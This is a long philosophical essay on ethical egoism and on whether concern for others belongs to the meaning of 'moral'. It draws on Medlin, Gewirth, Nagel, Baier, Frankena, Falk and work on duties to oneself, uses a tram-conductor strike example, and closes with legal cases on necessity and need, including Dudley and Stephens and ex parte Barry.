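In 1957 the Australian philosopher Brian Medlin made a different charge of inconsistency, which Hauptli (2013) sets out in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*. Medlin thought people cannot deduce their ultimate moral principles from facts, and that they assert these principles to express their own attitudes and produce similar attitudes in others. He therefore asked what attitudes a person expresses by saying that everyone ought to look after only themselves. Suppose Brian says this to Tom, Dick and Harry. He wants to come out on top himself and does not care about Tom, but he also wants Tom to come out on top and does not care about himself. The same applies to Dick and Harry. People often have conflicting desires, but Medlin thought a principle expressing them could not guide anybody's actions.

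Medlin also thought that egoists harm themselves by spreading their doctrine, because their converts will take advantage of them. An egoist might reply that everybody will be better off if each person looks after their own interests. Medlin regarded anyone who gives that reason as a utilitarian who is mistaken about the facts.

John Hospers answered that the egoist can hope that everyone *tries* to win, as a neutral spectator might at a match, without hoping that everyone wins. Jesse Kalin went further in "In Defense of Egoism" (1970) and argued that people can believe someone ought to do something without wanting that person to do it. A chess player may see that the opponent ought to move a bishop and give check, but hope that the opponent doesn't notice. An egoistic conductor can take the same attitude to the strike. If most of the others are going to strike anyway, each of them would gain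 $10 by going to work, so the egoist must say that each of them ought to work. But the egoist can still hope that at least 80 of them strike, because the strike will then win the egoist $30.

Kalin's reply seems right, but an egoist who relies on it will have to keep quiet about what others ought to do. The conductor who hopes the others will strike had better not tell them they ought to work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, egoists are also unlikely to blame people for failing to be selfish, or to justify themselves to others by appealing to egoism. These limits make egoism an odd doctrine to hold, though they don't make it inconsistent.

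### When two people cannot both do what they ought

Egoism can also require two people to do things that cannot both happen. Suppose the conductor will do best by getting into the depot and the union organiser will do best by keeping the conductor out. Ethical egoism then implies that the conductor morally ought to get in and the organiser morally ought to prevent it. In 1972 Richmond Campbell argued that no true moral theory could imply this, because if two people each ought to do something in a situation, it must be possible for both to do it.

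Tilley (2023), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, rejects Campbell's principle with an example. If Mel climbs a mountain, his mother will give $2 million to charity in his name. If Nell stops him by taking some of his climbing gear, his father, who worries about Mel's safety, will give $30 million in Nell's name. Nell could do this but isn't going to, and Mel knows it. Mel ought to climb, since nothing else he can do will raise any money, and Nell ought to stop him, since that would raise 15 times as much. A utilitarian would accept both conclusions, so if Campbell's principle refuted egoism, it would refute utilitarianism too. Tilley reports, and shares, a long-standing consensus that all the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to show that egoism was inconsistent failed, although he finds the earlier replies to Campbell unsatisfactory.

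In Tilley's example, the conflict arises only because Nell is not going to do what she ought. If she were, Mel could not make the climb and so would have no duty to. Egoists can get into conflicts that are harder to escape. Gauthier imagines that Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane is there. Whatever they choose, one of them would have done better by choosing differently. This cannot happen to two utilitarians, because when they produce the best total result available, neither could have done better by acting otherwise. Egoism therefore lacks utilitarianism's guarantee that everyone can succeed in following it at once. But most games lack such a guarantee too, and it still makes sense to say that each player ought to try to win.

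Gauthier thought the charge of inconsistency had no simple answer. He put more weight on the charge that egoism is self-defeating, because egoists often get less of what they want than some non-egoists do. If every conductor in the strike does what is best for themselves, an egoist can expect that either nobody strikes or exactly 80 do. The conductors are much better off if 80 strike, but egoism does not specify how to reach that outcome or which 80 should strike. Gauthier concluded that it is rational for people who can cooperate to act on a moral principle if they expect others to do the same. This may give the conductor a reason to join the strike but, like the egoist's own arguments for cooperating, it does little for the passengers.

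### Why egoism declined

Sidgwick thought that nobody had defeated egoism, yet a generation later few British moral philosophers took it seriously. Shaver credits this mainly to an objection that H. A. Prichard introduced and A. C. Ewing later stated best. They objected that egoism gives the wrong reasons, even when it recommends the right act. If a conductor can easily pull a child off the tram rails, an egoist might recommend doing so because the passengers will be grateful. But the fact that the child will otherwise die also seems to be a reason, whether or not the conductor gains anything. An egoist has to deny this, and also has to deny that a promise by itself gives anyone a reason to keep it.

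As Shaver admits, the objection will not move an egoist who really denies that the child's danger is a reason. But most people are more confident that it is a reason than they are in any argument against it. Historically, egoists usually relied on psychological egoism, which Batson's experiments count against. Bishop Joseph Butler attacked this view in the eighteenth century. He pointed out that people often benefit from an activity only because they want it for its own sake. Someone with no desire to play hockey, for example, would get little out of playing. Moran re-examines Butler's argument in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* (2025).

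Rational egoism, whose "ought" is not specifically moral, is the most defensible form of egoism. Someone can hold it without believing that happiness is private property or wanting anybody else to succeed. In an essay in *Why Be Moral?* (Himmelmann and Louden, eds., 2015), Ivar Labukt even argues that most people have selfish reasons to be at least as moral as they are, partly because a troubled conscience is unpleasant and moral projects can give life a structure. He admits that these reasons do not apply to everyone in all circumstances.

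Rational egoism may be arbitrary. If somebody proposed to care only about people with blue eyes, we would ask why, and we can ask the same of egoists, who propose to care only about themselves. They can answer that "it will make me better off" sounds like a good reason for doing something, unlike "they have blue eyes". Sidgwick also thought that the difference between one person and another was fundamental, and did not see how anyone could prove that it should not affect a person's ultimate aims.

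Derek Parfit pressed the charge in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Egoists think that people should give up a small benefit now for a larger one later, for example by saving for a pension. Parfit asked why a conductor who does not care about old age should do so. If the egoist replies that only the amount of good matters, and not when it comes, somebody can add that it does not matter who gets it either. If the egoist says instead that people have reason to pursue only what they care about now, the conductor has no reason to save. An egoist could naturally defend a middle position by saying that the old conductor will be the same person as the young one, while the passengers are other people. But Parfit doubted that identity was what mattered. He imagined a surgeon transplanting each half of someone's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the same memories and goals.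 They cannot both be the original person, since they are not each other, yet it would seem reasonable for that person to care about both in advance.

### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that even a completely selfish person is committed to respecting others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* summarises his argument, which he first set out fully in *Reason and Morality* (1978). A conductor could follow it in the first person:

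1. I act for a purpose, which I think is worth achieving.
2. I cannot act successfully without freedom and well-being, whatever my purposes are, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to freedom and well-being, which means that other people ought at least not to interfere with my having them.
4. What justifies my claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes to fulfil.
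5. I must therefore accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

The first step does not require the purpose to be a moral one, so it applies even to a burglar who thinks that getting into the house is worth the effort. Gewirth defined freedom as control over one's own behaviour through informed and unforced choice. He divided well-being into three levels. The basic level includes life, health, food and shelter. The next protects what people already have, for instance from theft, broken promises and unsafe working conditions. The highest includes things that enable people to do more, such as education, self-esteem and income. None of these definitions depends on a view about the strike, so the conductor and the organiser could both accept them.

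Gewirth called his method "dialectically necessary". It is dialectical because it starts from what agents themselves accept and works out what else they must accept. It is necessary because he thought no agent could avoid the starting point, whereas people can avoid an argument addressed to chess players by not playing chess. He concluded that every rational agent must *believe* that all agents have rights. He did not argue directly from the fact that people are agents to the conclusion that they have rights. He thought nobody could have a better reason to respect other people's rights than being logically unable to deny them.

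A conductor might accept the first three steps but claim the right only because they are a tram conductor, or because they are the particular person they are. Gewirth answered that people who make such a claim must admit that they would lose the right if they lost the feature they base it on. But they would still be agents who needed freedom and well-being, and so would still have to claim the right. It is also unclear why selfish agents should claim what agents in general need rather than what their own projects need. A conductor who is saving for a gramophone may care far more about that than about education. Per Bauhn, in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), notes that philosophers have paid less attention to this question. He argues that prudence, as Gewirth understood it, makes people identify with the role of an agent in general. That seems sensible for conductors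 who expect to have other purposes once they have paid for the gramophone.

### From "I must have this" to "others ought not to interfere"

Most critics have attacked the third step, in which a need becomes a right. Gewirth defends it in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* by considering an agent who refuses to claim the right. This agent must deny that other people ought to leave the agent's freedom and well-being alone, and so must accept that they may interfere. The agent must then accept that it is permissible for the agent not to have freedom and well-being, which contradicts the agent's belief that "I must have freedom and well-being."

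Chess shows why this is doubtful. A player who says "I must keep my queen" can agree that the opponent may take it. The "must" is about what the player needs to win and the "may" is about what the rules allow the opponent to do, so they don't contradict each other. Gewirth said that in his argument "must" and "may" are both based on the agent's own requirements. They would then contradict each other, but "others ought not to interfere" would mean only that the agent needs them not to. The organiser can agree that the conductor needs the depot gate open and still ask why that is a reason to open it.

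Martin Golding raised a related objection. Amoralists, who accept no moral claims, may never talk about rights. They can refuse to say that others ought to leave them alone without saying that others may interfere. Gewirth had already considered this objection and thought that even amoralists must use the word "ought". A conductor who will die without some medicine, for example, must accept "I ought to get the medicine". According to Gewirth, it follows that "I ought to be free to get it", and then that "other people ought not to stop me". The first statement is hard for a sane person to reject, but the last adds a demand on other people, which is what Gewirth needed to justify.

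In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams objected that an argument like Gewirth's treats agents as if they were making laws. If the conductor were drawing up rules for the whole city, leaving out a rule against interference would amount to permitting it. But the conductor is only deciding whether to go to work. People making such a decision naturally hope that nobody will stop them, and may take steps to prevent it, without laying down any rule. Requiring them to think like lawmakers for everybody would already require much of the impartiality that the argument is meant to establish.

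Alasdair MacIntyre objected that a right is quite different from a need, a want or a benefit. If I have a right to something, it follows that others ought not to stop me from having it, unless some other consideration outweighs the right. This does not follow if I merely need it. He also thought that people can claim rights only where socially established rules give the claims meaning, and that many societies have had no such rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared belief in universal human rights to belief in witches and unicorns.

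Gewirth's reply to Golding partly answers MacIntyre too. He pointed out that slaves have claimed rights against masters who recognised no rule in their favour, and everyone understood what they meant. This is good evidence that people can claim rights without any agreement. But the slaves were presumably saying that slavery was wrong, not just bad for them, so their example does not show that a purely selfish need can support a right.

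### Beyleveld's defence

The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, which looks back on that book, he denies that Gewirth confused two kinds of "must". Agents who understand what agency is cannot be indifferent to losing their freedom and well-being. They must oppose the loss, and he thinks this opposition commits them to claiming rights. He also maintains that the argument can reach its conclusion without first showing that selfish agents must claim rights.

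If Agnes and Brian are both agents, Agnes must accept that she ought to defend the conditions of her own agency, and Brian must accept the same about his. An egoist can agree with both statements. Beyleveld needs to show that Agnes must also treat Brian's requirement as binding on her. He argues that her own requirement follows solely from her being an agent, so she must hold that being an agent is enough to require others to respect the conditions of one's agency. Since Brian is also an agent, this would require her to respect the conditions of his.

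An egoist might reply along the lines of Gauthier's nuclear waste example. Agnes can agree that being an agent gives everyone a reason, but say that each person's reason is to protect *their own* agency. She then applies the same rule to herself and Brian. To rule this out, Beyleveld needs a stronger principle, that Brian's needs give reasons to Agnes as well as to Brian. This is close to what Moore assumed. Beyleveld's argument is more detailed than Moore's, but it does not seem to show that someone who rejects the stronger principle has misunderstood what it is to be an agent.

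Beyleveld has also offered simpler arguments for people who already accept that agents deserve impartial treatment. One starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. He argues that anyone who sincerely grants people a right must also grant them a right to the means they need to exercise it, and that people cannot exercise any right without freedom and well-being. This argument is better suited to most conductors, who probably believe in human rights, but it has no force against someone who thinks that only their own needs count.

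### Nagel on impersonal reasons

Thomas Nagel argued directly for the stronger principle in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He thought that a person who sees themselves as just one person among others, all equally real, must be able to recognise their own reasons from an impersonal point of view, as reasons for anyone. *Egoism and the Structure of Practical Reasoning* (1985), a Brown University dissertation, used Nagel's work against Kalin and argued that egoistic reasoning lacks objectivity by Kalin's own criteria. In 1986 Nagel gave a more intuitive argument. When I have a headache, my reason to get rid of it seems to be how it feels, not that it is mine. If so, I also have a reason to relieve the same pain in a passenger. This is quite persuasive about severe pain, although an egoist can insist that the pain is bad only *for* the person who has it. The argument is less persuasive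 about people's projects. If a conductor has always wanted to climb a particular mountain, it is not obvious that strangers have any reason to help, and Nagel came to accept that some reasons of this kind belong only to the person whose project it is.

### What the conductor would have to give up

Moore's argument, if sound, would exclude both the exclusive claim and the priority claim. He thought people should choose between their own good and someone else's as they would between the goods of two strangers, so he would not even have allowed the conductor to give extra weight to the $10. Medlin's and Campbell's arguments, if sound, would exclude the claims that everyone must serve only their own needs and that everyone must put their own needs first. But they would leave people free to put themselves first, since two people may both be permitted to try for the last seat on a tram. Prichard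 and Ewing's objection excludes only the exclusive claim, since someone can agree that the child on the rails gives them a reason and still think that self-interest counts for more.

Gewirth's conclusion would rule out both the exclusive claim and the claim that one's own freedom and well-being matter more than anyone else's. People could still favour themselves when nobody's freedom or well-being is at stake, and they would have to help others only when they could do so without losing anything comparable to what the others would gain. Nagel's argument about pain would rule out both claims about pain, but would still allow a priority claim about projects.

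On Gewirth's view, a conductor who needs the wage for food can demand that others not interfere, and ask for help if they can easily give it. A passenger who needs a tram to get to hospital can demand the same of the conductor. On Beyleveld's version, agents can release others from these duties and have no strict duties to themselves, except to obey the principle itself. So a conductor could not say "morality requires me to work" just because of a need for the wage, even a vital one.

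All of this depends on the disputed step. A conductor who rejects it can say "I need my wage, and that is a reason for me" without contradiction, while admitting that the passengers' needs are reasons for the passengers. But few people claim only this much. If strikers block the depot gate, the conductor will probably say, "You ought to let me through, because I need my wage." Someone who says this sincerely, and not just to get through the gate, is treating one person's need as a reason for other people to act. It is then very hard to explain why the strikers' or the passengers' needs should not be reasons for the conductor.

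## Making concern for others part of what "moral" means

A conductor who says only that the need for a wage is "a reason for me" may still want to call it a moral reason. Some philosophers reply that it cannot be one, because a claim based only on the speaker's own needs is not a moral claim. Zink suspected that Dewey implicitly assumed this in saying that all moral conduct relies on the Ethical Postulate. Several philosophers said so explicitly in the mid-twentieth century. If they are right, the exclusive claim fails because of what "moral" means, and no proof about human nature or the conditions of agency is needed.

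### Baier's rules for everyone

Kurt Baier, who published *The Moral Point of View* in 1958, thought that a set of rules had to pass several tests to count as a morality. Gert (2005), in *Baier, Kurt (1917–)*, explains that some of these tests concern only the form of the rules. All normal adults must be able to learn the rules, and the rules must not become pointless or impossible to follow if people teach them to everyone. "Enjoy what strikes win, but never join one" fails the second test, because there would be no strikes if everybody followed it.

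"Look after yourself" seems to pass, since everyone could learn and follow it. Baier therefore added a test of content, that moral rules must be for the good of everyone alike. *Moral Point of View Theories* (Nielsen, 1999) quotes Baier as saying that people who take the moral point of view treat everyone the rules govern as "equally important 'centres' of cravings, impulses, desires, needs, aims and aspirations". This rules out both the exclusive claim and the claim that people must give their own needs priority, but it allows the equal claim, because the conductor is one of the centres.

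The test does not settle whether to strike. A strike that costs each passenger a dollar is hardly good for everyone alike, but neither is a rule that keeps conductors on low wages. Gert observes that Baier's examples, such as rules against killing, cruelty and cheating, all forbid harming people, and that Baier did not think morality requires whatever act has the best consequences. On that reading, the conductor should ask whether taking the $30 without striking cheats the strikers, and need not add up anyone's gains and losses.

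### Frankena's test of reasons

The American philosopher William Frankena also wanted the concept of morality to include a social element. In *Ethics*, Frankena (1973) compared morality to a language or a state, which exists before any individual joins in and continues after that person dies. Prudence may recommend the same conduct as morality, such as honesty, but it starts from what the agent wants. Frankena allowed that individuals can work out their own moralities, provided they take the moral point of view.

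He thought that we can tell which point of view people are taking from the reasons they give. If I say you ought to do something because it will help you succeed in business, my judgement is prudential. If my reason is that it will produce a striking contrast of colours, my judgement is aesthetic, and if it is that you will keep a promise or help someone, my judgement is moral. Frankena's full definition has four conditions. Slightly simplified, people take the moral point of view if:

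1. they are judging such things as actions, motives, people or traits of character;
2. they are willing to make the same judgement about anyone in the same position;
3. their reasons are facts about the good or harm that these things do to sentient beings, or about how they distribute it;
4. when they judge their own conduct, their reasons include its effects on others, if it affects any.

The fourth condition excludes the exclusive claim, which appeals only to the speaker's own needs. If a conductor says only "I ought to work, because I need my wage", that is a prudential judgement. Adding "and the passengers need to get home" makes it a moral one, though it may be mistaken. The definition is not circular in the way that "legitimate needs" was, because the conductor and the union organiser can agree on whether a reason mentions the passengers even while they disagree about the strike.

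These conditions are weaker than Baier's test. Someone could count the passengers' losses at a tenth of their value and still meet all four, so the priority claim still qualifies as a moral claim. Nielsen reports that Frankena, like Baier, also required equal respect for all persons, or a belief in their equal worth. This requirement would make the priority claim much harder to state in moral terms.

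### Can an egoist have a morality?

Other philosophers identify a morality by the part it plays in someone's life. *Moral Point of View* (Bloomfield, 2019) sets out this formal view, on which a person's morality consists of the principles about what to do that they treat as supremely authoritative. By this definition, Gandhi and Hitler both had a morality. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare added that moral judgements must be universal. Anyone who says that one person ought to do something must say the same of everybody in an exactly similar situation, and the judgement can't depend on naming particular individuals.

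Ethical egoism satisfies Hare's requirement of universality, because egoists say that each person ought to serve their own interests. A conductor might instead hold that only the conductor should be selfish, while everyone else stays honest and kind and so remains easy to exploit. This view, which Bloomfield calls "ethical solipsism", fails Hare's test, but the solipsist lives by it as firmly as other people live by their principles. Bloomfield concludes that even the requirement of universality is not neutral between ways of life.

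Frankena found it paradoxical that a prudential or aesthetic judgement could become moral just because someone gives it priority over everything else. Suppose a man neglects his children for the sake of a beautiful garden. On the formal view, gardening may be his morality, but most people would say he is putting it ahead of morality.

This is a good reason to want some limit on the content of morality, but it does not show how narrow the limit should be. Philippa Foot, another Oxford philosopher, argued that we cannot make sense of someone who morally praises people for clasping their hands three times an hour without further explanation. Egoism needs no such explanation, since everybody understands why a person might put their own interests first. Bloomfield therefore thinks that we can exclude the hand-clasper without taking sides on any moral question, but that we beg the question if we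 exclude the solipsist.

Baier's test excludes more than egoism. Nielsen, a former moral-point-of-view theorist, reports the complaint that Baier had described only modern liberal morality. Aristotle, the Icelanders of the sagas and the members of caste societies did not think that everyone counts equally, so on Baier's definition they had no morality. Nielsen suggests that defenders could accept this and offer the definition as an account of morality in liberal societies. But the agent in Zink's objection could then claim to have a different kind of morality. Frankena's four conditions are less open to this complaint, because a chieftain who fights to protect his kin is thinking of others, even if he does not count everyone equally.

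We may not need a single definition of "moral" for every purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (2002), anthropologists and psychologists need to identify moral codes without prejudging their contents. An anthropologist could report that egoism is the morality of a certain city, meaning only that its people live by it. That report would not help a conductor who wants to show that working is right. Wong argues in *Morality, Definition of* that philosophers often take one definition for granted when they argue about the content and authority of morality, and that the variety of meanings undermines their arguments.

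### Falk's In and Out

The philosopher W. D. Falk's "Morality, Self, and Others", reprinted in the collection *Morality and Self-Interest* (Bloomfield 2008), is a dialogue on this subject. One speaker, Out, holds that people have moral duties only because of others, and so would have none alone on a desert island. The other, In, whose tutor admired Aristotle, learned as a child to share sweets and later to work, save money and stay off drink, and considers all of this moral education.

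Out says that neglecting to brush one's own teeth is a different offence from failing to provide dentures for others. In agrees that people blame us only for the second, but says this is because our neglect of ourselves does not threaten them. In eventually offers to accept Out's use of the word "moral", but Out insists that personal reasons are also less binding than social ones. In replies that a lay analyst, who treats patients without a medical degree, is not a doctor, but that this does not show whether a lay analyst can cure people. Similarly, we can stipulate that no personal "ought" is a moral "ought", but this does not show how much personal reasons matter.

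Falk seems to me right about this, and a defender of Dewey should find it sobering.

People use "moral" both for reasons that concern others and for reasons that settle what to do. A definition can guarantee either feature, but it cannot guarantee that the same reasons have both. If moral reasons are defined as those that concern others, the egoist can ask why they should settle what to do. The egoist can also accept that moral reasons are whatever settles what to do, and claim that self-interest settles it.

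Falk also explained why duties to others feel more binding. We say "ought" when someone needs a push. We might tell a convalescent who has lost his appetite that he ought to eat his breakfast, but it would be strange to tell a hungry man that. Most people need more urging to look after others than to look after themselves. If human beings were the other way round, Falk thought, most of their duties would be to take proper care of themselves. Perhaps "I ought to work, because I need my wage" sounds odd as a statement of duty because the conductor usually wants to work anyway.

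### "Why be moral?"

An egoist can give up the word "moral" without much regret. The conductor might say, "Call it prudence, then. Why should morality govern what I do?"

Stephen Toulmin, another founder of this school, thought that this was not a real question. Nielsen says that, on Toulmin's view, it is like asking why all emerald things are green. If "should" means "morally should", the answer is trivial. If it means "should, out of self-interest", the conductor wants a selfish reason for acting unselfishly. But the conductor may instead be asking what there is most reason to do, all things considered. That question is not trivial, though Copp doubted that it has an answer.

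Baier thought it did have one. He wrote that everyone benefits if everyone accepts moral principles as overruling self-interest. The strike illustrates this if we consider only the conductors, who do better under a rule that requires them all to strike than when each follows self-interest. According to Gert, Baier also argued that anyone choosing a world to live in would pick one in which moral reasons outrank selfish ones.

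This explains why the conductors should want such a rule, but not why one of them should obey it when 80 others are already striking. Nielsen separates "Why should we be moral?" from "Why should I be moral?" and thinks Baier answered only the first. Gert also reports considerable doubt about whether Baier showed that reason supports morality.

Frankena admitted that a moral person may have a worse life. He suggested that anyone who asks why they should be moral consider what life they would choose if they were free, impartial and fully informed. Many might choose a moral one. But an egoist has no reason to choose impartially, and the argument is much weaker without that condition. Ten years later, in a passage that Nielsen quotes, Frankena conceded that neither he nor his allies could show that "being moral is actually part of the rational life".

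Nielsen is less gloomy. He thinks reason permits a moral life without requiring one, and that in reasonably stable societies acting decently is usually in one's own interest. When it isn't, a free rider may be no less rational than anyone else, and we may simply have to decide what sort of person to be.

### What the egoist gives up

An egoist who can't call his view "moral" does lose something. Frankena quotes the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who says that someone who calls a man his enemy is using the language of self-love. If he calls the man vicious instead, he expects his audience to agree, so he has to adopt a point of view they can share.

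A conductor who now appeals only to prudence can therefore call the pickets enemies, threaten them or bargain with them, but cannot complain that it is morally wrong of them to block the gate. If the union excuses members who object to strikes on grounds of conscience, this conductor does not qualify. The passengers and strikers have no reason to defer to the conductor's claim as they might to a moral objection. They may still sympathise with the conductor's need, even though the conductor refuses to sympathise with theirs.

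The definition also makes the disagreement clearer. The conductor and the organiser disagree about whether other people's needs give the conductor a reason to act, and they have to argue about that directly. They no longer have two rival moralities, one of which concerns only the conductor.

### The carer who neglects herself

A definition that requires concern for others might exclude too much. Imagine a woman who has looked after her father for six years, sleeps badly and keeps postponing a hospital test. Her friends tell her that she ought to go. If they mean that her father will suffer when she collapses, the duty is to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such duties self-regarding and says that everyone accepts them. Whether she owes it to herself to take the test is more controversial. Suppose that her brother would gladly take over, so that nobody depends on her health.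 According to Out, postponing the test would then be unwise, but it would not be a moral matter.

Falk's character In would disagree. In imagines advising a woman tied to a demanding parent, "You ought to consider yourself, and so break away now". Frankena's four conditions allow this to be moral advice, because they require her to consider how her choice affects her father but not to put him first. They would even let a castaway make moral judgements about how to live alone, because the fourth condition applies only if the castaway's conduct affects others.

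Marcus Singer's 1959 argument that nobody can literally owe themselves anything is a more serious threat to the carer's duty, because it does not depend on defining morality as social. If she owed herself the test, she could release herself from the duty whenever she liked, so it would not bind her. Singer concluded that the idea of a duty to oneself, taken literally, "involves a contradiction" (quoted in Wick, 1960, *More About Duties to Oneself*).

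One reply is that some duties to oneself cannot be waived. Immanuel Kant believed in duties to oneself, but *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended* quotes him as saying that they "do not at all relate to well-being". On this view, neglecting one's long-term health is imprudent but not in itself immoral. A Kantian could still object if the carer treated herself as her father's servant. In a dissertation, Kanygina goes further and argues that people's value as persons gives them a duty of well-being as well as a duty of self-respect. A duty of well-being would cover the hospital test more directly.

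Paul Schofield replies that a person occupies different perspectives at different times. Baehni (2023), in a review of Schofield's book, considers this the first compelling way out of Singer's objection. The carer decides at 45 whether to have the test, but she will live with the illness at 55. If she owes the test to herself at 55, she cannot cancel the duty at 45, because the power to cancel it belongs to her later perspective. Her position is therefore more like that of someone who owes a duty to another person.

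It works less well for someone who will die soon and has no distant future to protect. Schofield therefore adds that a person can occupy more than one perspective at once, each based on a different practical identity. If the carer is a musician as well as a daughter, she might, as a daughter, wrong herself as a musician.

Kanygina objects that Schofield's account does not fit how people experience such duties. She also raises a puzzle about identity, since our choices help determine which later perspectives will exist. If the carer gives up nursing her father, she may have quite different concerns at 55, and then the perspective from which she would have complained about the neglected test will never exist. Schofield's account also gives no clear way to choose between a greater total benefit spread over many perspectives and a greater benefit for each perspective. The carer might face this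 choice if a treatment offered her a longer life of lower quality.

Muñoz's *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* argues instead that people can release themselves from duties without contradiction. Promises help show how this could be true. If you promise to return a friend's book by Friday, the friend can let you keep it longer, but you are bound until then. Likewise, the carer could be bound to have the test until she releases herself. Merely failing to turn up does not release her. If she puts off the appointment while admitting that she ought to go, she has broken her duty without cancelling it.

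A friend who gives up a claim because you bullied them has not freely released you. Similarly, if the carer cancels the test because her father has made her feel that her own life does not matter, she may not have freely released herself. This seems to describe many carers better than Singer's view, on which they owe themselves nothing and so have nothing to waive. But on Muñoz's view, a carer who thinks it over calmly and decides to risk her health would be free to do so.

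A conductor might therefore say "I owe it to myself to work" and mean it literally. If Muñoz is right, that could be true, but the conductor could also waive the duty and join the strike. If Schofield is right, a conductor who faces eviction may owe something to their future self, who will be looking for a room next month, and may be unable to waive that duty today. On either view, the passengers can also have claims on the conductor, so the conductor's needs are not the only ones that count.

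On Frankena's definition, a conductor who says "I need my wage" and refuses to consider anybody else has not made a moral claim. But "I need my wage as much as you need yours" is a moral claim, and the organiser will have to answer it by comparing their needs.

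## Courts and statutes that must decide whose needs count

A philosopher can leave open whether the conductor's or the organiser's need is greater, but judges and council officials have to decide such questions because somebody is waiting for a verdict or a home help. They also have to deal with people's tendency to judge their own needs to be large, a problem that most of the philosophical theories don't address.

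### The sailors and the cabin boy

On 5 July 1884 a storm forced the crew of an English yacht, Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks and 17-year-old Richard Parker, into an open boat 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. They had two tins of turnips and no water except the rain they could catch. According to the jury's findings in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), they caught a small turtle on the fourth day and finished it on the twelfth. On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens suggested killing someone to save the rest, but Brooks would not agree. Dudley later proposed drawing lots, but Brooks refused again, and nobody consulted Parker. On the twentieth day, with Stephens's agreement, Dudley killed the boy as he lay helpless. The three men lived on his body for four days until a passing ship picked them up.

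The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker would probably have died before them. It also found no more need to kill him than to kill any of the others. The jurors did not know whether the killing was murder and left the question to the judges.

Five judges of the Queen's Bench Division held unanimously that the killing was murder. Lord Coleridge, giving their reasons, said that English law had accepted necessity as an excuse for a private killing only in self-defence, and Parker had attacked nobody. A starving man could not plead necessity even for stealing food. The judges sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, and the Crown later reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

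Dudley and Stephens plainly had a vital need for food, and the judges did not deny it. Lord Coleridge objected that the defence "leaves to him who is to profit by it to determine the necessity". The two men had chosen Parker, the youngest and weakest person in the boat. They also could not know that the killing was necessary. A ship might have come the next day, or never, and in either case Parker's death would have achieved nothing.

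This is a good reason to distrust what desperate people decide, but it does not fully explain the verdict. Twelve jurors with nothing to gain found that the men had no appreciable chance of surviving without killing someone. If the plea's only fault had been that the sailors judged their own case, the jury's finding would have corrected it. The judges evidently thought that even a real necessity would not justify killing Parker. Lord Coleridge said that preserving one's own life is generally a duty, but that it may be a higher duty to sacrifice it, as when a ship's crew has passengers to save. He also asked how anyone could compare the value of lives, and whether to do so by strength, intellect or something else.

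Another of the judges, Mr Justice Grove, pointed out that under this defence, if no ship had come, two of the three survivors could lawfully have killed the third, and then the stronger of the last two could have killed the weaker. Three people might have been lawfully killed to give the fourth a chance of surviving. Few people would choose to board a boat under that rule, though an egoist can accept it without contradiction.

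The judges ruled out more than selfish claims. Dudley and Stephens had talked about their families, and adding up welfare might well favour three lives over the last few days of a dying boy, but the judges rejected that calculation too. They were not impressed by fairer ways of choosing a victim either. An American court had decided that sailors should not throw passengers overboard without a ballot, and Lord Coleridge called this ground "somewhat strange". So the sailors could not have justified the killing by putting their own needs above Parker's, and apparently could not have justified it by counting everyone's needs equally, since a lottery would have given Parker's life the same weight as Dudley's.

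English judges raised the problem of self-judgement again in *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), when homeless people who had moved into empty council houses pleaded necessity. Lord Denning rejected the plea because "each man would say his need was greater than the next man's" (reproduced by the University of Western Ontario). He told the squatters to appeal to the council.

### Michael Barry's laundry

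A council that pays for help also has an interest in whose needs count. Michael Barry, born in 1915, lived alone in Gloucestershire. He had suffered a slight stroke and several heart attacks, saw poorly and walked with a frame. In 1992 the county council decided that he needed help twice a week with shopping, laundry, cleaning and collecting his pension, and meals on wheels four days a week. It reached the same conclusion a year later. In September 1994 it wrote to him that it would stop the cleaning and laundry because central government had cut its funds by £2.5 million and it could not meet the demand.

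The Chronically Sick and Disabled Persons Act 1970 required a council to arrange help for a disabled resident if it was satisfied that this was necessary to meet the person's needs. In *Regina v. Gloucestershire County Council, ex parte Barry* (1997), Barry argued that his needs had not changed, and the council replied that it could consider its own resources when it assessed them. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found for the council by three votes to two.

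Lord Nicholls, in the majority, found Barry's argument "alluring" but mistaken. His own reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Social workers cannot decide whether someone needs a service without some standard, and people disagree about what an acceptable standard of living is.
2. The council therefore has to set the standard for its area.
3. In setting it, the council should compare the benefit of each service with its cost.
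4. How much a cost matters depends on how much money the payer has.
5. So a council with less money may set a stricter standard of need.

Lord Clyde agreed, and compared the council to a shopper who, if his resources were limited, would have to need a thing very much before he was satisfied that it was necessary to buy it. Barry's lawyers had complained that taking resources into account would leave people with unmet needs. Lord Clyde answered that, strictly speaking, "no unmet need will exist" if the council measures necessity by the proper criteria.

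This reasoning is circular. The Act made the council's duty depend on what Barry needed, but on Lord Clyde's analysis, what it was necessary to provide could depend on what the council could afford. The council met Barry's needs in 1993 by washing his sheets, and if it tightened its criteria in 1994 and stopped washing them, it would still be meeting his needs, even though the sheets were as dirty as before. The earlier definition of legitimate needs was circular because it assumed a moral verdict. This one assumes a budget, with the similar effect that nobody can use the person's needs to criticise the amount of help.

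Lord Lloyd, dissenting, described need as "the lack of what is essential for the ordinary business of living". He thought a social worker could assess it by the standards of a civilised society, much as a heart specialist decides who needs a bypass. Resources might limit what a council provided, but he could not see how they helped to measure the need. He said a child who needs new shoes does not need them less because the parents cannot afford them. If a council could reduce people's needs by raising its criteria, its duty would be only a power to help when it chose.

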